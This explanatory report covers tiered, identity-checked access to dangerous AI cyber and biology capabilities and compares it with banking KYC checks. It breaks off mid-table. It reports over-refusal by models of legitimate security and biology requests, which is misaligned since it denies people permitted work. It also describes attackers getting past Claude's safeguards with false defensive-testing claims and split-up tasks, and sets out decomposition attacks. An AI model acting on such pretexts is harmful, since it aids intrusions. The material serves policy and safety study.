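# Graduated access to dangerous AI capabilities: identity checks, track records and trust levels

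## What is graduated access, and why do AI companies use it?

Graduated access means opening an AI model's more dangerous abilities step by step to users who first give the company reason to trust them. Anyone with an account can use the ordinary model, but a user who proves their identity, shows a professional need or has a long clean history may get a version that refuses less. A company's scheme for approving such users is called a trusted-access programme. OpenAI opened one for cybersecurity work in February 2026.

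Graduated access applies to dual-use capabilities, which are model abilities that can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. One example is writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which defenders do to prove that a flaw matters. Another is planning laboratory work with a pathogen. By default, companies restrict these capabilities with safeguards, meaning refusals trained into the model and separate filters that block or reroute requests. An access level, or tier, is a defined set of capabilities or loosened safeguards available only to users who meet stated conditions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) distinguishes methods that gate a capability the model still has from methods that keep the model from having it. Graduated access relies mostly on gating, so the dangerous capability stays in the system and safety depends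 heavily on who gets access.

### One request, two people

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as its example of an ambiguous request. The request might come from a security tester who wants to patch the code, or from a criminal who stole the file from someone else's server.

A filter that works on text alone makes the same decision for identical requests. If it refuses, neither the criminal nor the tester gets help, and refusing the tester is over-refusal. If it allows the request, both get help, and helping the criminal is under-refusal. A better classifier would not fix this, because the text doesn't show who owns the code or what the person will do with the answer. Most real requests contain more clues than five words can, but an attacker who knows which clues work can type them too.

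Attackers can also exploit the ambiguity. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a plainly harmful question into several that look harmless. A model would refuse to explain how to change a virus so that it escapes the immune system, but it may well explain which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which a vaccine researcher would also want to know.

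### Why a typed explanation is weak evidence

AI companies can let users explain why they want help, but users can lie. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. To get past the model's training, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told it that it was doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and the company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

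The lie took the attackers almost no effort and Claude had no way to check it, so having to lie in a chat window was clearly not much of an obstacle. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation and banned the accounts. This is Anthropic's account of its own product. It also doesn't show that an identity check would have stopped the group, since a state sponsor could presumably supply a real firm with real employees.

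Models also refuse honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems, so every request was legitimate. Three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2 percent of them. The rate was 21.8 percent when the student claimed some authorisation ("I'm on the blue team") and 11.6 percent otherwise. When the researchers reworded prompts to remove the claim, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Newer models may do better on these prompts, but if they believe such claims, the next hacking group can exploit that, and if they don't, they will turn away defenders.

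### What a company can check instead

A company can use several kinds of evidence about a user, and evidence is more useful when it is hard to fake. Identity verification checks that an applicant is a particular real person or registered organisation. Authentication checks at each sign-in that the person using an account is its approved holder. A legitimacy check tests whether an identified user has a lawful, credible need for the capability. A track record is what the company knows about a user's past conduct, on its own service or elsewhere.

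It is easy to run these together, so take an invented applicant, Peter Lang, who says that he tests hospital networks for a living.

Suppose Peter passes identity verification by sending a genuine passport and a live photo that matches it. He may still have no hospital client, an earlier ban for fraud, and a password that a thief is already using.

Or suppose the passport is a forgery, but Peter signs in with a hardware key, a small device that only he holds. Authentication correctly confirms that the same man is signing in each time, but the company has the wrong name for him and knows nothing about his clients or his past.

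A man applying for access might submit a real contract with a hospital that describes exactly the sort of work that needs the capability. The contract makes the need credible, but he is not Peter Lang, the person it names. He found it in Lang's email, his account is a day old, and he shares the login with two friends.

Finally, the account might have a clean three-year record, all of it routine programming, but nobody ever checked the name on it. In this case, Peter has just sold the login to a stranger who has no client.

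### How the pieces could fit together

Wybitul's framework connects this kind of evidence to a filter. It is only a proposal, but it describes the mechanism more explicitly than most.

The company first sorts sensitive knowledge into content categories, with help from experts in each field. The experts rate each part of the work with a pathogen (obtaining it, growing it, purifying it, running the special equipment) by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends, because labelling a whole organism as dangerous would be too crude. They then set a verification requirement for each sensitive category. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

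Users would verify themselves through existing services. For the middle categories, a commercial identity check or a researcher registry would be enough, at a one-time cost of under $2 per user. Wybitul expects these checks mainly to deter people and to leave a trail for investigators. For the riskiest categories, the company would rely on certificates that governments issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

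While the model is answering, a classifier tests whether the output belongs to a restricted category. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the credentials for that category, and sends the answer if they do. If they don't, and the classifier is confident, the system refuses and shows the user which verification would unlock the answer. In borderline cases, it can let the model finish, keep fuller logs and review the text before the user gets it. Because the system refuses grey-zone content by default, splitting a harmful question into harmless-looking ones no longer helps an attacker much without the right credentials.

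The classifier is the hard part to build. A company could train a separate model for each group of users, which is robust but very expensive. It could put filters outside the model, as companies already do, but these are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit this. Wybitul made a more original suggestion, to store each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own module inside one model, but this was entirely theoretical in 2025.

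Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues have since tested a closely related approach in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Their method steers much of what a model learns from, say, virology papers into a small add-on module, which the company can switch off for users without clearance. With the module off, the model performed on the missing subject much like one that had never been trained on the material. A short round of retraining also restored less of the knowledge than it did after "unlearning", the older method of removing knowledge from a finished model. One training run produced five versions of the model for about a fifth of the cost of training five separately. However, the largest model had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies now sell.

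Wybitul's paper is more cautious than its title. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs. Some certificates may be too hard to get, or may not exist in a researcher's country. Classifiers will flag some innocent answers. A system that ties real names to requests also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

Wybitul argues that access controls can only improve on over-refusal, because a company can limit verification to requests it would otherwise refuse. This is true for users, who lose nothing, but less clearly true for safety, because content that nobody could get before now reaches everyone who passes the check, including anyone using a stolen login. Wybitul replies that companies can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. That may be possible, but the paper offers no data on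 whether any real check is that strict.

When a model under-refuses, requiring verification takes away access that users already have. To estimate how much use this would affect, Wybitul searched the topic labels of a million Claude conversations for biology keywords and found that matching topics made up 0.85 percent. So even a crude verification requirement covering all of pathogen biology would affect fewer than one request in a hundred. That average is reassuring, but a virologist might run into the requirement all day.

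### Where the idea came from

The idea predates the current programmes by several years. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers had focused too much on which models to publish and which to keep secret. They could instead let people use a model over the internet without giving them a copy, so that the developer could set rules, watch for breaches and withdraw access later. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which only approved users could reach, and he also mentioned tiered access for different types of user.

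A year later Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggested that AI developers adopt "know your customer" checks, the banks' term for identifying and monitoring clients. They also wanted developers to judge users by their behaviour over many outputs, and not by one output at a time. To decide whether a restriction is worth its cost, they proposed multiplying two ratios:

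Value Ratio = total harm from misuse ÷ total value of legitimate use

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on legitimate uses)

A larger product means a stronger case for restriction. When testers and criminals send identical requests, a text filter catches the same share of both, so the first part of the Targetedness Ratio is 1. Checks on the person are meant to raise this number. If a check stopped 80 percent of criminals and 10 percent of testers (invented figures), the number would be 8.

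Google DeepMind's April safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes a measure that restricts dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses. Recent proposals go further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), from October, would require identity checks, logging and revocable access for all of the most capable systems, and would set a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

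### How often models get it wrong

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures both over-refusal and under-refusal in biology. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts. Of these, 249 cover the narrowest and most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens, and a model should answer them only for a few vetted safety testers. Another 149 cover dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering, and a model should answer them for verified researchers but not for the public. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are deliberately borderline, and a model should always answer them.

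The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. On the 398 restricted prompts, correct refusals ranged from 5.6 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 96.4 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6, the best at refusing restricted prompts, also answered the fewest harmless ones, at 76.3 percent. Its mistakes clustered near the boundary between harmless and restricted prompts.

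That trade can improve. Between May and July 2026, the correct refusals of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while its answers to harmless prompts barely changed. Better safeguards can evidently help a good deal even when the company doesn't know who is asking. Scores can also fall, as GPT-5.5's did by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12. The scores measure only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was accurate or would have helped an attacker, and the researchers tried no jailbreaks.

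Better filters cannot settle how models should handle the 149 dual-use prompts, more than a quarter of the total, because the right response depends on who is asking. The models had no verified information about the user, so Marshall and colleagues had to score refusal as correct, even though a working virologist would call it a failure. They recommend opening this material to verified scientists under institutional oversight. They also warn that people may share or fake credentials, and that intent is harder to verify than identity.

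Older industries have dealt with versions of these problems for decades. Banks, like AI companies, have to verify a new customer's identity and then monitor how the customer uses the account. Lenders give a new borrower a small limit and raise it as the borrower repays, much as an AI company might open higher access levels to users with a clean track record. Online marketplaces let strangers trade based on ratings from past sales. An AI company would be doing something similar if it decided access using a trust score, which is a number or grade that summarises a user's track record.

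## What must a user show to reach each level today?

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, an individual with a paid account can reach the first level of loosened cybersecurity safeguards by passing a government ID check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key. Above that level, both companies currently take applications only from organisations, and they ask about the business, its testers and its security. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access.

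Most people who write software don't need approval. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (revised 6 October 2026), anyone can use the ordinary models to review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts. Users need approval for work that those models block, such as checking that an exploit works or running a penetration test (an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its public models as conservative and says they stop most cyber work.

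### Anthropic's three levels

The programme had a single level until October. It now has three, and all include Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class of model for cybersecurity and biology. The public version of that model, Claude Fable, blocks dual-use requests in both fields. A user who moves up a level keeps the same models, but they refuse fewer requests.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
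|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, attack detection, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, imitation of real attackers, development of exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
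| Evidence | Identity or business verification; a description of the security work | The same, plus proof of an established testing team or firm | Verification, authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced at least weekly. From 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant sign-in and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant sign-in, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
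| Users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, longer at present because of demand | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

A red team is a group that plays the attacker. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model without a person signing in, so anyone who copies the key can use the model too. Phishing-resistant sign-in uses a method, such as a hardware key, that a fake login page can't capture.

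Anthropic bans some activities at every level: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request that states malicious intent. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a power-grid tester with Specialized Access gets the same refusals about biological viruses as everyone else.

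By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data so it can watch for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Mythos or Fable can use the programme with zero data retention, but only for internal work. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so only organisations with an exemption can join through it.

Red Team Access has the most detailed evidence rules, and they depend on who is applying. An established testing firm needs one item in its own name, which can be a recent credit in the CVE list (the public catalogue of software flaws), authority to assign CVE entries, full membership of FIRST (a forum of incident response teams), or an accreditation such as CREST. A smaller firm with none of these needs four things: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services,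 two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months.

A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme. A current ISO 27001 certificate is enough, as is a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws and has run for at least 12 months. The company must also name the team and its lead, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it must show certificates, public research or a redacted test report. Government teams face similar rules but don't have to document a wider security programme.

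Anthropic prefers evidence that its reviewers can check at the source, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It may still turn down an applicant who has everything on the list.

Peter Lang, the invented hospital tester, could apply for Defense Access as an individual by showing his passport, taking a live selfie and describing his work, and he could expect an answer in two days. Defense Access would help him analyse malware, but penetration testing belongs to Red Team Access, so he would have to apply for that as a business. His one-man firm could qualify with a recent CVE credit. Without a credit, membership or accreditation, it would need a second certified tester, so Peter would fail regardless of how many hospitals he had tested.

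He would also need another approval because the hospitals are clients. Anthropic treats security work for customers as external use and approves each service separately. Such work is usually a managed service, in which the firm's own staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A company officer, presumably Peter in this case, has to sign off on the application.

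Anthropic leaves some of the checking to larger organisations. The rules require verification of the organisation and of the person who applies, but they don't describe an identity check on each of the 75 people who may then use Red Team Access. The organisation can add only members of the team named in its application. Anthropic also relies on the organisation's word for many of the security controls, including that it runs background checks and controls its devices. Anthropic's software enforces some of the other requirements. In its developer console, a workspace (a separate area within a company's account) can't use the two higher levels unless API keys are switched off, and an organisation that exceeds its seat limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

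### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the company's two current levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. Moving up a level changes which models a user can reach and how much those models refuse. Users need a further approval on top of Red for one specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, so in practice there are three steps.

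| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Sorting vulnerabilities, secure code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Advanced authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | The same kinds of work as Red |
| Who may apply | Adults, companies and governments | Business and enterprise organisations | Organisations that already have Red |
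| Checks | ID check for individuals; business verification and a suitability review for organisations | A separate decision on eligibility | A separate approval for this model |
| Account security | For individuals, two secure sign-in methods, one of them a physical key | Single sign-on across the organisation | The Red controls; API requests must also come from listed internet addresses |
| Models with reduced refusals | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Those, plus GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber |

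As the bottom row shows, a Blue user using GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest general models, gets the same safeguards as somebody OpenAI has never checked. To get fewer refusals, the user has to choose an older model or belong to an organisation with Red. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users. Anthropic's first level, by contrast, includes its newest Mythos model.

Individuals must secure their accounts with a key certified under FIDO2, a standard for secure sign-in, before OpenAI will start the identity check. The secret stored on the key must be impossible to copy to another device, so a passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI originally announced the requirement for 1 September, and its current rules gave existing users until 1 October. A user who later removes the key can lose approval, and has to repeat the identity check and apply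 again to get it back.

Organisations follow a longer route, described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The organisation fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-verification company, then asks the organisation's contact to complete a "Know Your Business" check. After that, OpenAI assesses whether the organisation is eligible and suitable.

OpenAI's assessment covers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion is about how useful an applicant is, not how trustworthy. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security capabilities and planned work, but unlike Anthropic, it doesn't publish a list of sufficient evidence, so an applicant can't tell in advance whether a CVE credit would be enough.

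Approval alone doesn't give users access, because every setting is off by default. An owner of the organisation's API account must turn Daybreak on for a specific project, which can't be the default one. People who use Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, through their ChatGPT accounts need a role assigned by a workspace owner, and must also turn on a toggle themselves before making a request. This limits the harm from a leaked key, since a key from, say, the customer-service project wouldn't give access to the less restricted models.

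OpenAI provides a test prompt for checking that the switches work. The administrator asks the model for a demonstration exploit for a known flaw in React, a widely used web toolkit, to be run only on a local machine. With the right access, the model may build and test the exploit; otherwise, it may offer to write a tool that detects the flaw.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, grants access for internal use by default. It excludes security services offered to others from ordinary Daybreak access and directs companies with customer-facing work to a partner programme. Peter could get Blue as an individual, but he couldn't apply for Red under his own name, and the normal terms wouldn't cover his hospital contracts in any case.

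### How big is each step?

In August, OpenAI used an internal test to compare its levels. The test measured how often each model complied with advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack, getting around a login, or turning limited access to a machine into full control.

| Model and level | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
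| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

One published example is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without Blue.

The difference between half a point and 93 points comes from the two kinds of safeguard. Blue removes the external filters that screen cybersecurity requests but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. On this test, those refusals alone stopped almost everything. Red gives access to a different model, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

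The test consists of requests that Blue was never meant to allow, so it doesn't show how useful Blue is for the malware analysis and incident response that Blue users mostly do. OpenAI gives no completion rates for that work. For a tester who needs exploit chains, Blue behaves much like the ordinary model, so someone who cheats their way into Blue gains little on these requests. Red answers nearly all of them, so the decision to approve an organisation for Red carries most of the risk.

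The figures measure willingness, not ability. OpenAI also ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a full exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did best under the standard limit of 300 turns, ahead of the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber. The specialised model did better on an easier exploit test but worse on one that graded vulnerability reports.

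The Blue model evidently wrote serious exploits in that benchmark, which makes the 2.0 percent harder to interpret. The figure can't be the share of all exploit work that Blue allows, and a user who presents a task the way the benchmark does might get much further. OpenAI built the test to show how far the new model reduced refusals, and it doesn't give the number of requests.

The two Cyber models also show that the access a level gives can change while its name stays the same. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent of the requests, and its successor completed 95.0 percent. Every organisation with Red is eligible for the successor, so these organisations gained a far more permissive model without having to prove anything more. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Cyber and required the extra approval.

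### From one ID check to several levels

OpenAI's February pilot was much simpler. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce friction from safeguards. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described the check as a photo of a government ID that Persona processed. Security teams that wanted more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave only a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and had no public levels through which others could qualify (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic later explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it wanted the organisations behind the most critical software to find and fix flaws before similar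 models became generally available or reached attackers. Other security teams could apply to the older, single-level version of the Cyber Verification Program, which loosened safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models.

A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI widened its own programme. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it promised access for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added further levels. The highest level offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that has fewer restrictions and can analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access" and would rely on objective criteria such as identity verification, automating the process over time.

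The current rules only partly follow that principle. An ID check is fairly objective, but an assessment of how much an applicant strengthens the ecosystem isn't. OpenAI's support staff also can't tell a rejected individual which checks led to the rejection.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) introduced the first partner organisations, from open-source security teams to large enterprises. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May as a limited preview, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

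Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) put the original group at about 50 organizations and the added group at 150. The additions included power, water, healthcare and communications companies and, according to the Financial Times, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) gave nearly the same figures and noted that most of the first partners were American.

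Cyber Security News described Glasswing as a programme for approximately 200 vetted organisations. That is the total after the June expansion, up from 50 at launch. It may not have lasted long, because Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 on 12 June and at first restored it only for a set of US organisations. The figure of 200 is therefore best read as a count for early June.

By then, both companies were converging on selective access, which lets them sell their most capable cyber models while keeping control of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The day the report was published, Anthropic announced Fable 5, which rerouted some high-risk cybersecurity and biology questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

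In August, Anthropic added a way to use Mythos that requires much less of the user. Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a particular output, such as a patch. Companies on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They could not prompt the model during the scan, and a person had to approve every patch. Anthropic also began helping security vendors build Mythos into their products on similar terms.

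A defender who only wants to fix flaws may not need to apply for a higher level, but a penetration tester probably will, because a tester needs to steer the attack.

The three-level programme followed on 6 October. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. It gives infrastructure operators another way to get help, and most of them don't need Specialized Access. Anthropic reserves that level for teams that attack such systems with permission, so running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company.

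### In biology, the institution applies

OpenAI's access programmes for biology depend more heavily on the applicant's institution. Through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI offers vetted organisations its general models for legitimate work in the life sciences. The person who fills in the form must have a verifiable identity, a real affiliation and the authority to act for the organisation. The research must also fit the institution's mission.

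The organisation then confirms that staff can report misconduct, that it has controls against insiders who abuse their access, and that a named person oversees use of the programme. If it suspects unauthorised access or misuse, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can demand more documents at any time, and can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. These terms give the organisation strong reasons to supervise its scientists, but OpenAI will often depend on it to notice and report problems.

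GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for life-science research, has stricter conditions. OpenAI's *Request access* requires an eligible institution to show that its research has a clear public benefit, that it has strong safety oversight, and that it gives access only to people with a defined and approved need. The person applying must also pass a government ID check and supply basic business information. A harmless project might still be turned down if it has no clear public benefit. Because the release is limited, OpenAI may also reject some applicants now who could get access later.

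OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a scheme in which OpenAI sponsors trusted developers who build defences against biological threats, paying for their access. Qualified developers in any country can apply. One of the first to be sponsored is Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous ones. At the same time, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions. OpenAI's collaborators include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine coalition CEPI.

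OpenAI also runs a separate scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI judges them on governance, biosafety and security.

In August, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Fable would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, which left researchers in biology and chemistry with the weaker Opus models. Anthropic was also setting up a programme with the US government to give life-science professionals access to Mythos, and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now describes the model as available to vetted organisations for both cybersecurity and life-science research.

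The August announcement also included 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions for scientists. To get them, a lab head had to verify their position at an academic or nonprofit institution. This verification didn't loosen the biology safeguards, so a verified virologist still couldn't ask Fable professional questions.

### How far does a track record count?

A record earned elsewhere can help an applicant qualify for access. Under its rules for Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit, a bug bounty programme that has run for a year, a year-old business registration or a client reference, depending on the type of applicant.

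These items are evidence of different things. A CVE credit suggests that a firm found a real flaw and that the flaw became public in an orderly way, which is some evidence of skill and good conduct. A client reference suggests that someone was satisfied with the work. A business registration shows only that the firm has existed for a year. A tester's certificate shows skill, which a criminal may also have.

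OpenAI is less specific. In April, it spoke of widening access based on "trust signals" but didn't define them. In February, it sought teams with a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but this was for a $10 million grant scheme that paid for use of its models and didn't itself raise anyone's access level.

Users can lose access because of how they use the service. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies, and a firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme. Anthropic can use the data it retains to detect violations.

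Users can also lose access without misusing the model. An individual OpenAI user can lose Blue by removing a security key, and some Blue users lost their approval because of a fault in the company's verification process.

Neither company's published rules raise a user's level automatically after a period of clean use. At Anthropic, someone with Defense Access who wants Red Team Access has to apply through an eligible organisation and meet the same evidence rules as a newcomer. The only advantage mentioned in the rules is that the organisation keeps Defense Access during the review, which is a small one because newcomers also get any lower level they qualify for while they wait. At OpenAI, a user approved for Blue needs a separate decision to get Red.

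Reviewers may still consider good conduct, since both companies keep wide discretion and OpenAI lists "risk considerations" among its factors. A long history of ordinary security work would be an obvious thing to look at. But neither company tells users whether a clean record would help, or how much.

OpenAI makes a few exceptions for people it approved earlier. Some customers have kept GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is closed to new applicants, and some individuals still hold Red, although individuals can no longer apply for it. They keep this access because of the earlier approval, not because of good behaviour since then.

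Access at each of the present levels therefore depends on what users can prove, and time on the service doesn't count. Even if Peter used Defense Access for five years without a violation, his firm would still need the CVE credit or the second certified tester.

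## What do identity checks in banking achieve?

Banks are legally required to carry out know your customer (KYC) checks, which tie each account to a real person when a firm does them properly. But field experiments have found that many firms don't, and researchers still disagree about how much crime the system prevents.

### From passport to suspicion report

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering (disguising where criminal money came from). The current version, FATF (2012), was last updated in June 2026 and leaves each country to adapt the measures to its own legal system. In the US, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) writes many of the detailed rules. Suppose Peter Lang, the invented hospital tester, wants a US bank account for his one-man firm.

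The bank identifies Peter and the firm, then looks for the firm's beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), the bank collects each owner's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number (or another permitted number), and verifies who they are. This is simple if Peter owns the firm directly. If a company in another country owns it, the bank has to follow the chain of ownership until it reaches a person.

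According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, under a FinCEN order that took effect on 13 February 2026, US banks no longer have to check who owns a company every time it opens an account. They must now check when the company opens its first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, and whenever their own risk procedures call for it.

The bank also rates the customer's risk, based on facts such as their country, type of business and expected payments. A local consultant would probably get a low rating and ordinary checks. People in prominent public office get stricter checks, known as enhanced due diligence, because they have more opportunity to take bribes. The bank might ask them where their money came from and review their accounts more often. FATF calls matching checks to risk the "risk-based approach".

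Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. Suppose Peter's firm usually receives a few thousand dollars a month from hospitals, and one day it receives $400,000 from an unknown company and sends it abroad within hours. The bank's software should flag the payment for staff to review. If the bank finds the payment suspicious, it reports it to FinCEN and is not allowed to tell Peter about the report.

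### Buying an anonymous company by email

Criminals can get round these checks by holding accounts through a shell company, which has no real business of its own. Shell companies are legal and have honest uses. But *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) cites a review of 213 large-scale corruption cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts. FATF therefore requires the firms that set up and sell such companies, known as corporate service providers, to identify their buyers much as banks identify their customers.

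Sharman had tested some of these firms himself, and in 2012 a journalist from the US broadcaster NPR repeated the exercise. Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes how the journalist set up one company in Belize, a tax haven, and another in Delaware. The Belize firm followed the identity rule, but the Delaware firm asked no questions.

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman ran a worldwide experiment. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers. Each email asked the provider to set up a confidential company, and most also asked what identity documents it needed. They randomly varied the customer's profile so that differences in the replies would reflect the profile and not the choice of provider.

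The researchers counted a provider as fully compliant if it required a certified copy of photo ID, partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it required no photo ID. Most providers never replied. Of those that did, 48 percent failed to ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none, according to Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*.

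Rich countries did surprisingly badly on identity checks. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) calculated how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer without ID. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) used part of the same data to calculate how many replies fell short of full compliance.

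| Providers in | Approaches needed for an offer without ID | Replies that didn't require certified photo ID |
|---|---|---|
| OECD countries (mostly rich) | About 10 | 51.2% |
| Developing countries | 12 | 55.6% |
| Tax havens | More than 25 | 35.5% |

Tax havens did best on both measures. Providers in developing countries were somewhat more likely than those in rich countries to ask for some ID, but also more likely to accept an uncertified copy. The US stood out because only 22 percent of approaches there got a reply, but more than 40 percent of those replies offered a company without ID.

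Allred and colleagues had expected tax havens to comply more because these places depend heavily on selling companies and have little power to resist if FATF blacklists them. This plausible explanation suggests that firms can do the checks when they are made to. FATF's ratings of countries' rules were a poor guide to what firms did. Its rating for the rule on company ownership explained less than 4 percent of the variation in providers' behaviour.

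### Did riskier customers face stricter checks?

The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption profile worked in government procurement in a highly corrupt country. The terrorism profile was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. A further version of the email offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Zimmerman gives these results for providers outside the US:

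| Customer | No reply | Refused | No photo ID required | Uncertified photo ID | Certified photo ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
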